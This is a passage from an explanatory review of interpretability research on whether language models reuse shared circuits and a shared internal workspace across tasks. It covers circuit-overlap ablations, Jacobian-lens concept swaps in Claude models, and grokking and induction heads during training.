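The overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether one could do the other's task. The reversing circuit solved only 1 per cent of swapping problems. The circuit for repeating a string had an overlap of only 0.27 with the copying circuit, yet it solved 90 per cent of copying problems.

Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits. They tested them on "echo" problems, which require the model to output a string with its last symbol doubled. The circuit for repeating solves 6 per cent of these problems and the circuit for reversing solves none, but the combined circuit solves 78 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign of modular structure, although it is not obvious how reversing a string would help to double its last symbol.

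### Six tasks in five models

Most of the high overlaps so far come from tasks that researchers had reason to think were similar. Li and Subramani included tasks with much less in common: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the names task, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they scored every component on 1,000 prompts and kept the top 10 per cent on each prompt. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept on at least half the prompts. They then set those components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

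Removing a tenth of a model might damage it whichever tenth one chose, so they also ablated a matched random control. This was a set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of attention heads and MLP blocks. They define the necessity of a circuit as

(accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy.

With EAP-IG, necessity averaged 0.56, so the circuits mattered far more than random components. But they were not specific to their tasks, since ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

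Li and Subramani repeated the tests on individual MLP neurons. They also tried a second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP), which passes credit for the answer backwards through the network layer by layer. In the ablations, they replaced activations with averages as well as with zeros.

| Parts counted | Scoring method | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, averages |
|---|---|---|---|
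| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The circuits in the Gemma models consist mostly of MLP blocks, so the gap of 0.7 points is weaker evidence for shared machinery than it would be if the circuits were small and varied. Gemma 2 2B has 26 blocks, and the top 10 per cent of components on a typical prompt includes between 20 and 24 of them. Two random picks of 22 blocks from 26 would have an overlap of about 0.73. The matched control doesn't work here either, because only a few blocks remain outside the circuit to draw from. A model without most of its MLP blocks will also fail at nearly every task, which pushes the specificity gap towards zero whether or not the tasks share a procedure.

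Llama-3.2-3B has 28 blocks and 672 attention heads, and its circuits contain more heads than blocks. Two tasks' circuits typically share about 30 to 40 per cent of their combined components, compared with about 17 per cent for random picks with the same mix of heads and blocks. Some sharing therefore remains after this fairer correction for chance, though much less than in the headline figures.

The scoring methods also give different results. On the same prompts, component scores from EAP-IG and RelP have a rank correlation of only 0.36. The circuits that the two methods find for the same task have an overlap of 0.23, less than half the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Changing the method therefore changes the circuit more than changing the task does, so the 0.56 overlap reflects EAP-IG as much as the models. With both methods, neuron circuits are much more task-specific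 than component circuits, and this contrast is the safest result in the study.

When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in addition's circuit that were not in another task's, addition lost 95 per cent of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25 per cent. For every other task, ablating the components exclusive to it reduced accuracy on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. These models seem to rely heavily for addition on components that the other five tasks use far less.

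### Why neurons look so specific

The circuits of different tasks share few neurons. The overlap index never exceeds 0.19, except between the two sets of science questions, where it is between 0.35 and 0.56. This could mean that each task has its own rules inside the shared blocks.

But different prompts for the same task share few neurons either. On average, the neurons that recur on at least half of a task's prompts make up about 4 per cent of the circuit for any one prompt. For components, the figure is 89 per cent. The neurons used for addition vary from prompt to prompt even where they jointly carry out one procedure. So if 12 + 15 and 81 + 9 use mostly different neurons, low neuron overlap between addition and Boolean logic doesn't show that the two tasks use different procedures.

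A neuron count can miss the mechanism entirely, as in the names task, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features that recur across prompts did not hurt performance, but removing the top features for each individual prompt made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, and that the features that pick out the name vary with the prompt. A general procedure for choosing a name could well use different features for different names.

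Circuits can differ and still share a mechanism, even when researchers count larger parts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five Pythia models, using rare words in some runs and common words in others. The circuits differed, even between repeated runs on the same kind of words. But connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. This problem may be worse in larger models. In GPT-2 XL, the names and colours tasks share none of their ten most important heads, although some of those heads do the same job in both tasks.

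### Reuse during OLMo's pretraining

Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model, through ten checkpoints of a training run on about 4 trillion tokens. For each task, they identified the components that appeared in the circuits of at least 95 per cent of prompts and measured what share of an average prompt's circuit those components made up. In the first 32 billion tokens, the share was between 44 and 67 per cent, depending on the task. It later fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, it was 19 to 26 per cent for names, 7 to 19 per cent for addition and at most 7 per cent for Boolean logic.

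This measure compares inputs within one task, so it doesn't show whether different tasks came to share more or fewer components. OLMo-2-1B also stayed near chance on addition and the multiple-choice tasks for most of the run, and at 32 billion tokens its components were not solving those problems. The change may therefore not be a sign that training multiplies heuristics, with different prompts using increasingly different parts of the model. An untrained or barely trained model may simply process all prompts of the same format in much the same way.

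The names task is the exception. From 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, ablating a larger version of its circuit did much more harm than ablating random components. Reuse declined on this task too, so the decline is probably real. In the final stage of training, on curated data, accuracy on the questions about coloured objects rose from 38 to 98 per cent and reuse on that task rose to between 30 and 33 per cent, but reuse on names fell to 7 per cent. One model with 272 components is too little evidence to establish a general trend in either direction.

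### Machinery or plumbing

Li and Subramani consider two readings of the components that all tasks share. They could be general machinery, such as an operation that retrieves a relevant item from the prompt, whether that item is a name, a digit or a colour. Or they could do basic processing that every task needs, such as turning raw tokens into a usable form. In that case, ablating them would disrupt every task even if the model solved each one in a different way.

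In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks, which is half of the model's MLP blocks. Li and Subramani did not analyse what those blocks do, but they did examine the other three components, which are attention heads. One sends 76 per cent of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. Another attends to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions more than most heads do.

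The third head is the best candidate for a general mechanism. It sends 74 per cent of its attention to the body of the prompt, and much of that goes to whatever the task is about: 34 per cent to the digits in addition, 47 per cent to the names in the names task, and 47 per cent to the "true" and "false" values in Boolean logic. But this only shows what the head attends to. It could pass on digits and names in the same way, or later parts of the model could do something different with each.

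Work on other tasks also finds partial sharing. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines contextual entrainment, the tendency of models to reuse material from the prompt. Searches based on different relations between words return different sets of heads, but the sets share a core whose effect transfers from one relation to another. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports less sharing across six instruction-following tasks. In all six, heads mostly route information and neurons mostly store it or act on it, but the most important heads and neurons differ from task to task. Neurons found for one task usually help that task more than the others.

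To distinguish components that carry out a shared procedure from those that support processing in general, researchers need tasks on which disabling each kind would have different effects. Suppose a model has a shared procedure for carrying in addition. Disabling it should cause errors on 38 + 47 and on a sum of prices that needs a carry, but not on 31 + 42, which doesn't need one, or on questions about capital cities. Disabling general-purpose components would impair performance on all of these, and probably on ordinary text as well. The damage has to be mild enough for the model to keep working, because comparing tasks is of little use once accuracy has fallen to its minimum on all of them.

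A general mechanism should also respond to the same intervention in the same way, whichever task is using it. The repair of the colour task is evidence of this, since redirecting the inhibition heads affected the mover heads as expected from the names task. Swapping intermediate results between tasks, as Feucht and colleagues did with sums and months, is a stronger test.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested how much the effect of perturbing a component depends on the task. Their prompts stated whether there were links from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. In one task, the model had to say whether A leads to C through B, and in another, whether A links directly to C. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching between these tasks more than doubled the influence of one attention head on a later one, even though the facts in the prompt stayed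 the same. Influence also changed with the task in four larger models.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers used two simpler tasks, reading the first fact and reading the second. They switched each model from one task to the other by editing its internal state, without changing the written instruction. The same heads then responded more to the other fact. This is compatible with one general procedure that has a setting for which fact to read. But if only that setting had changed, the heads should have kept affecting later heads in the same way.

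To check this, Mohapatra and Bassett measured how changing one head's output altered a later head's output, before and after the edit, and used the measurements to predict the effect of a new change. In Gemma, using measurements from the matching condition reduced the prediction error by 53.6 per cent compared with using an average over both conditions, so the head's later effect depended on the task. In Qwen, the reduction was only 5.0 per cent. This is closer to what a single procedure with a setting would produce, but noisy measurements could also explain such a small reduction.

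## Testing whether many tasks read from one shared workspace

A language model that can name the capital of France can usually also name its language, continent and currency. The model might use a separate internal representation of France for each kind of question, or one representation for all four. Researchers can test this by replacing the representation of France with that of China, in the same way for every question, and checking whether all the answers change.

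Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They first built a tool, the Jacobian lens, to find a direction in the model's activations that represents "France" however the model is using the concept.

### From a small nudge to a list of words

A small nudge to the residual stream at a middle layer ℓ and token position t passes through the remaining layers and changes the final-layer stream at that position and every later one. For small nudges the change is proportional, so doubling the nudge doubles the change. A grid of numbers called a Jacobian matrix records the proportions.

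The matrix differs from prompt to prompt. If the question is how many legs a spider has, strengthening "spider" may mostly raise the score of "8". If the question is which animal spins webs, it raises the score of "spider". Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency to say a word, without the particular use a prompt makes of it. They therefore averaged over 1,000 passages of ordinary text and over all pairs of positions in which t′ is the same as t or later:

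J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The lens multiplies an activation by this average matrix and then applies the model's own last step, a matrix W_U that gives every token a score:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, it wrote only the sentence, but the lens listed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones.

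The calculation also gives each token a lens vector at each layer, which is the direction that raises the token's score on average. To swap France for China, the researchers measure how much of each lens vector the activation contains (call the amounts f and c) and exchange them:

h_new = h + (c − f) × v_France + (f − c) × v_China

If the activation has 5 units of France and 1 of China, the edit changes it to 1 of France and 5 of China. The edit leaves anything in the activation at right angles to both vectors unchanged.

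The logit lens, an older tool, omits J_ℓ and treats a middle layer as if it were the last. Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens picks up much of the same content, though less reliably and with much noise in earlier layers. The evidence for word-like intermediate steps therefore doesn't come only from the new tool.

### What the J-space is

The J-space is the set of activations that can be built by adding a few lens vectors with positive weights. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow up to 25 vectors, which is about how many are meaningfully active at once. They call the J-space a workspace, after a theory of conscious access in the brain, but take no position on whether the models have experiences.

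The J-space is best understood as a way of splitting each activation into a part that a few words describe well and a remainder. It is not a separate compartment, though both names suggest one. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors can span the whole activation space. Only the limit on how many can be used at once leaves anything outside the J-space.

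In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. Its content is coherent only from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers just predict the next token. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar division between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images as well as text.

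### One swap, many questions

After the swap, the model gave Beijing as France's capital, Chinese as its language and Asia as its continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the swap would have changed at most one answer if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

Other subjects gave less consistent results. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 16 kinds of question, four each about countries, months, animals and number words, and made 192 swaps. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded for countries and none of 48 for number words. Some swaps succeeded for months, but few did for animals.

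Most failures occurred where the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens. For number words, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model either handles small numbers outside the workspace or represents them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for the words. The second explanation would fit the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models, which represents a number as a position on several circles. Numbers can appear in the lens, though. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49, and the lens ranks 21 first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end. Patching confirmed that the computation depends on these values at those depths.

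### Swapping a step the model never writes down

In the France questions, the prompt contains the word the researchers swap. A harder test is to swap something the model has worked out for itself. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal and then give its number of legs. "Spider" appears in the lens but not in the prompt or the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

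The experiment used 50 two-step questions of this kind. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results can't establish a trend with size, because they come from only three commercial models that also differ in other ways.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against a trivial explanation for why the animal swap worked, which is that the lens vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8", so replacing it with the vector for "ant" might also add a little "6". If that were the reason, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

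Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space part of a concept matters more than the rest. For each hidden step, they computed a vector without the lens by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways. They split this vector into a J-space part, which carried roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder, and repeated the swaps on 90 two-step questions.

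| What the researchers swapped | Expected new answer came first |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the separately found vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space contents held fixed | 6% |

The last row shows that the remainder's effect is mostly indirect. Later layers use it to rebuild the concept in the J-space, and when the researchers prevent this, the remainder has little effect.

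Similar edits worked in individual examples of different tasks. Swapping "fight" for "light" at the start of a line of verse changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Another edit changed the answer to a question in Chinese.

### What the averaging favours

If many circuits read from the J-space, the model's weights should show it. In the middle layers, MLP blocks respond up to about ten times as strongly to lens vectors as to random directions. A small group of attention heads also copies lens vectors from one token to another. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the 1 per cent of heads that did this most clearly, the model reported concepts they had injected 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Its top next-token prediction changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when they ablated random heads.

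Some of this may follow from the way the lens works. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, proved that the strength with which the average matrix J responds to a direction v is a product of three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, measures how much a nudge along v changes the final layer on average. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is high when the effect stays the same from one later token to the next, and ρ_c is high when the effect is the same in different contexts. A direction with an effect of 10 and both consistencies at 0.9 scores 8.1, while one with twice the effect and the same token consistency but a context consistency of 0.1 scores 1.8.

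The lens therefore tends to select directions with strong, steady effects in every context, whether or not the model has a workspace. Lens vectors are mixtures of these directions, so it is not very surprising that the rest of the network responds to them more than to random ones. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction the lens selects can account for any share of the variance, however small or large, so a small share is not evidence that the direction is special. They tested the theory on two-layer transformers that had to track three hidden variables, and it largely predicted the order in which the lens would rank the variables. They have not tested it on a full-sized language model, and they take no position on whether the workspace exists.

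This objection is weaker against the two-step swaps. Adding the "ant" vector should, by construction, make the model more likely to output "ant", but not "6". To output "6", a later part of the model has to take the new animal and look up how many legs it has.

A more serious problem for studying heuristics is that the lens's averaging suppresses directions whose effect depends on context, and the variables inside a narrow rule could well have such context-dependent effects. The lens is good at finding a common format if there is one, but it can't show how many narrow rules operate alongside it.

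### Routine tasks bypass the workspace

Some tasks use a fact without reading it from the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in various languages and swapped the name of the language in the J-space, for example from Spanish to French. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, though only the first two depended on it.

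A test with line lengths gives stronger evidence for the same point. Claude can continue a text with fixed-width lines and break each line at about the right column, so it must keep track of the length somehow. While it does this, the lens shows no numbers, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties, at every position, does not move the line breaks. When asked how long a line is, the model answers 46, the lens shows many numbers, and the same swap changes the answer to 65. When the model is asked only for the number's first letter, the swap changes its answer from F to S.

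The model therefore still has both a special-purpose way of using line length and a more flexible one. If a general mechanism had absorbed the line-breaking routine, the swap should have moved the line breaks too. Consolidation is at best partial in this case, even though the model is a large commercial one.

### What the model loses without it

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each token, they removed the ten most active lens vectors from a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply delete the answer. Most of the model's predictions on ordinary text did not change, but accuracy on two-step reasoning fell to near zero when the ablation covered the most layers.

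The other tasks fell into two broad groups:

| Close to normal under the heaviest ablation | Worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Answering trivia questions |
| Classifying sentiment | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summarizing and writing sonnets |

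The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps take over storing intermediate results.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a split between automatic and flexible processing, but the two columns also differ in the form of the answer. The tasks on the left require the model to choose a label or an option, or to copy from a passage, while those on the right mostly require it to produce words that aren't in the prompt. Removing word-like directions could make producing those words harder even if no reasoning were involved. Trivia questions also fit the automatic-flexible split poorly, because they often need only one step of recall, which Gurnee and colleagues elsewhere count as automatic.

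Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" in a language model. The finding that automatic tasks survive the ablation would then be true by definition. A real test would require predicting which tasks will fail, and they say they can't yet do this for an arbitrary task.

### A common format and a common procedure

Even if everything Gurnee and colleagues report about the swaps is right, it would not follow that the model solves different problems in the same way. In the France example, the model might have one general procedure for finding a property of a thing, with "capital" or "currency" as a setting. It might equally have four separate tables, for capitals, languages, continents and currencies, and look up the same "France" vector in each. In either case, replacing France with China would change all four answers.

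The swaps show that several operations accept the same input, but consolidation also requires the operations themselves to be shared. Feucht and colleagues came closer to showing this for addition, finding that several tasks use the same neurons to add. A common format could produce the overlap between different tasks' components without any common procedure, since every task would need parts that read and write that format.

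One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues does change which operation the model performs, rather than the input to that operation. They showed the model a series of choices between A and B, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to decide whether to repeat its choice or switch. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" before the model answered. Swapping these contents between the happy and sad prompts flipped the choice in both directions. This is more like changing the setting of a procedure, but it involves a single task with two possible answers. It would be stronger evidence of a shared workspace if "switch", taken from this task, had the right effect in an unrelated one.

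Interference between tasks is another sign that they share something. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about two subjects, such as citrus fruits and farm animals. Words for both appeared at the same token about as often as expected if neither subject affected the other. The researchers then replaced one subject with a sum. At tokens where one of the two showed up in the lens, the other did so only 9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 29 per cent. The answer to the sum reached the top of the lens in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when the model had only the sum to think about. The tasks therefore compete for something, but it could be room in the common format rather than a common procedure.

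The lens also shows only a loose collection of words. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how the model relates them. A general procedure has to keep track of which item plays which role, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect any such structure.

### Base models and small models

Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished Claude model with its base model. The base model already had a J-space that affected its output, so later training did not create the J-space, though it did change what the J-space contains. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the finished model while it was still reading the message. At the same point in the base model, the lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels".

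An independent researcher ran a small preregistered replication on five much smaller models, two from OpenAI's GPT-2 family (2019) and three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (2025). Each model tried 90 two-step questions, and the researcher then swapped the hidden step in the questions it answered correctly.

| Model | Correct answers out of 90 | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7 | 0 of 7 |
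| GPT-2, 355 million | 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 8 | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 28 | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, base model | 37 | 18 of 37 (49%) |

The base model did best, which supports the finding that the format comes from pretraining. The samples are small, so three successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 75 per cent. But the difference between 0 of 22 in GPT-2 and 32 of 73 in Qwen3 is too large to attribute to chance.

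In GPT-2, the hidden step was readable in the lens for 13 of the 22 correct answers, but swapping it never produced the new answer. The models may have associated the question directly with the answer, without using the intermediate step. GPT-2 would then be relying on a heuristic where the other family uses something more general, which is the kind of difference that consolidation would produce. Alternatively, GPT-2 may use the step in a form that the lens vectors don't match.

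The researcher concluded that modern pretraining matters and size does not. An effect of pretraining is plausible, although the two families differ in data, architecture and tokenizer, and five models are too few to show which difference is responsible. The results don't rule out an effect of size, because the smallest Qwen3 model is larger than the largest GPT-2 model, and a threshold somewhere between 355 and 600 million parameters would produce the same table. Overall ability is a less likely explanation, because the larger GPT-2 answered more questions correctly than the smallest Qwen3.

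Murphy and Brostow (2026) covered a much wider range of sizes in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They computed lens vectors for 45 open models, including 23 language models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. Within each model, they measured how similar the lens vectors for 1,456 common words are to one another. For instance, the vector for "dog" should be closer to the one for "puppy" than to the one for "carburetor". They then measured how well these patterns of similarity agree between models from different families, on a scale where unrelated patterns score about 0 and identical ones score 1.

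In late layers, the average agreement was 0.78. The matrices that turn the final layer into token scores agree at 0.64 by themselves, so the layers before them add to the similarity. Agreement rose with size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. The models' lens vectors are also partly interchangeable. Murphy and Brostow used 6,000 words to fit a single rotation from one model's vectors to another's, then used it to transfer the vectors for 300 other words. Adding a transferred vector to the second model shifted its scores for other words in a pattern similar to that from adding the model's own vector (a correlation of 0.72 to 0.78).

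This measures agreement between models, whereas consolidation is about tasks sharing mechanisms within one model. Two models could arrange "dog" and "puppy" in the same way and each still use separate rules for every task, so the plateau does not mean that consolidation stops at 1 billion parameters. It does suggest that small models already arrange words much as large ones do. If so, the greater abilities of large models probably come from how they use that arrangement.

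Gurnee and colleagues don't know how early in pretraining the J-space appears, or whether it appears gradually or abruptly. Fitting a lens to each checkpoint of an open model would help answer both questions and need not be expensive, since the replication used only 100 documents per model and ran on a desktop computer and free cloud services.

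## Following one network through training

To see a general mechanism replace narrower rules, researchers have to compare a network's checkpoints from before, during and after the change. They have done this most completely for small networks that learn modular arithmetic.

### A jump in accuracy long after memorisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in mathematical tables. One table covered division modulo 97, where the answer to x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, ignoring multiples of 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

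Power and colleagues trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the other half. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the unseen half, it showed little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps, and came close to 100 per cent accuracy only after nearly a million. They called this late improvement grokking.

The delay depended on the amount of training data. For a table of permutations, when the training set was close to the smallest that worked, removing 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose closer together. The networks failed to generalise at all on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the training examples, even when trained on 95 per cent of the entries.

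### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned when this happened. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 = 7, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network adds by rotation:

1. It represents each number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa) for five values of w. Each is 2πk/113, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
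2. Its attention heads and MLP block combine the two numbers into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. It scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five values of w.

For the right answer, each cosine is 1, so the total is 5 if all five count equally. For an answer that is too high by 8, the first cosine is 0.998, almost the same as for the right answer. The other four are −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418, so the total is only about 1.4. Combining several rotations therefore makes the right answer easier to distinguish from a wrong one than a single rotation would.

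This is the Clock method. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the trigonometric identity behind the second step in full-sized language models, but Nanda and colleagues found it in the small network's MLP activity. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing every frequency except those five improved them.

### Progress that test accuracy hides

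Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how far each checkpoint had got in learning it. They used two versions of the loss, a measure of prediction error. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the output, so this loss falls as the rotation method improves. For the excluded loss, they removed those five frequencies and tested the network on its training examples. This loss stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on rotation.

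| Phase | Passes through the training data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | Low |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Low |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Jumps |

The general mechanism therefore develops over thousands of training passes while test accuracy hardly changes. Test accuracy jumps when the network loses its memorised answers, which until then interfere with the general mechanism on unseen sums.

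A memorised answer is the narrowest possible heuristic, since it covers a single input. In this network, a general mechanism clearly replaces thousands of memorised answers. But the network has only one task, so the experiment cannot show whether several tasks would come to share the mechanism, as consolidation requires. The two measures also cannot give early warning of the jump, because researchers have to know the final algorithm before they can compute them. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

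### Weight decay and the sharpness of the jump

Weight decay shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at every training step, which favours solutions that work with small weights. The rotation method needs less total weight than the memorised answers, so once it works, weight decay tends to remove the memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the process as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits.

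Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages complicated solutions). Weight decay can't be essential everywhere, because Power and colleagues didn't use it in the million-step run. In their other experiments, though, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data as networks trained with most other changes.

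Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain what keeps the network learning after it has fitted its training examples. Weight decay constantly pulls the outputs slightly short of their targets, and the shortfall is largest for patterns that the network represents weakly. In a two-layer network, the share of a pattern still missing from the output is

missing share = 2λ / (Λ + 2λ),

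where λ is the strength of weight decay, suitably scaled, and Λ measures how readily training can change the output along that pattern. If λ is 1, a pattern with Λ = 198 is 1 per cent short, and one with Λ = 2 is 50 per cent short. The remaining error then strengthens the weak patterns that belong to the task, including the waves used for modular addition.

This growth is smooth, but accuracy depends on which answer has the highest score. Suppose that on every unseen sum the right answer starts 1 point behind its strongest rival and gains 0.1 points every 1,000 steps. Accuracy stays at zero for 10,000 steps and then jumps to 100 per cent. If the starting gap varied widely between sums, accuracy would rise gradually. A sharp jump therefore requires the right answer to overtake its rivals on many sums at about the same time, but it does not require a sudden change inside the network.

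The theory also predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, multiplied by the weight decay. Halving either should double the delay. Pracher and colleagues confirmed this across 7,560 combinations of the two settings in small networks, and found the same scaling in one-block transformers. Too much weight decay kept the networks from generalising, or even from fitting the training data.

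The derivation follows one pattern at a time and assumes that leftover error strengthens that pattern. The researchers also estimated the threshold for generalising by fitting it to their results instead of measuring it inside the networks. The timing rule alone is weak evidence of feature learning, because it also holds for linear models, whose features never change.

### Grokking without a new mechanism

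A late jump in accuracy doesn't by itself establish that a new mechanism has formed. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no circuits to reorganise. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the algorithmic tasks where it had first appeared. Whether learning comes late depends largely on the training setup.

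The evidence for a new mechanism in modular addition comes from analyzing the network's internal computations. Even in this task, different training settings can produce different circuits for the same sums, according to findings reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which proposes one abstract algorithm that covers them.

Networks can share a method without it being obvious from their circuits. In a network trained on modular multiplication, the circuits look dense and irregular under the usual tools for analysing waves. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they become simple once each number is relabelled by its exponent when written as a power of a fixed base. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network multiplies by adding these exponents, much as other networks add numbers.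 But these networks were trained separately, so the result doesn't show whether a network that learned both operations would use one circuit for them.

### Induction heads in language models

Language models also acquire induction heads, a well-studied general mechanism, quite suddenly. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". It needs a head in an earlier layer to copy information about each token to the token after it. The induction head can then find the token that followed the earlier "cat" and make it a more likely prediction. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the mechanism is general and not a list of common phrases.

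*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which for a large model is the first 1 or 2 per cent. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, so the extra context now multiplied the probability of the right token by about 1.5 on a typical prediction. The change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

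On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Durs" with "leys" after earlier appearances of the name. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". A general mechanism can make some predictions worse while improving the average.

To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that even a one-layer model could form the mechanism. One-layer models then gained the ability they had lacked, and deeper models gained it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the ability. For large models, the researchers had only correlational evidence, from as few as 15 checkpoints, and other mechanisms may have formed during the same part of training.

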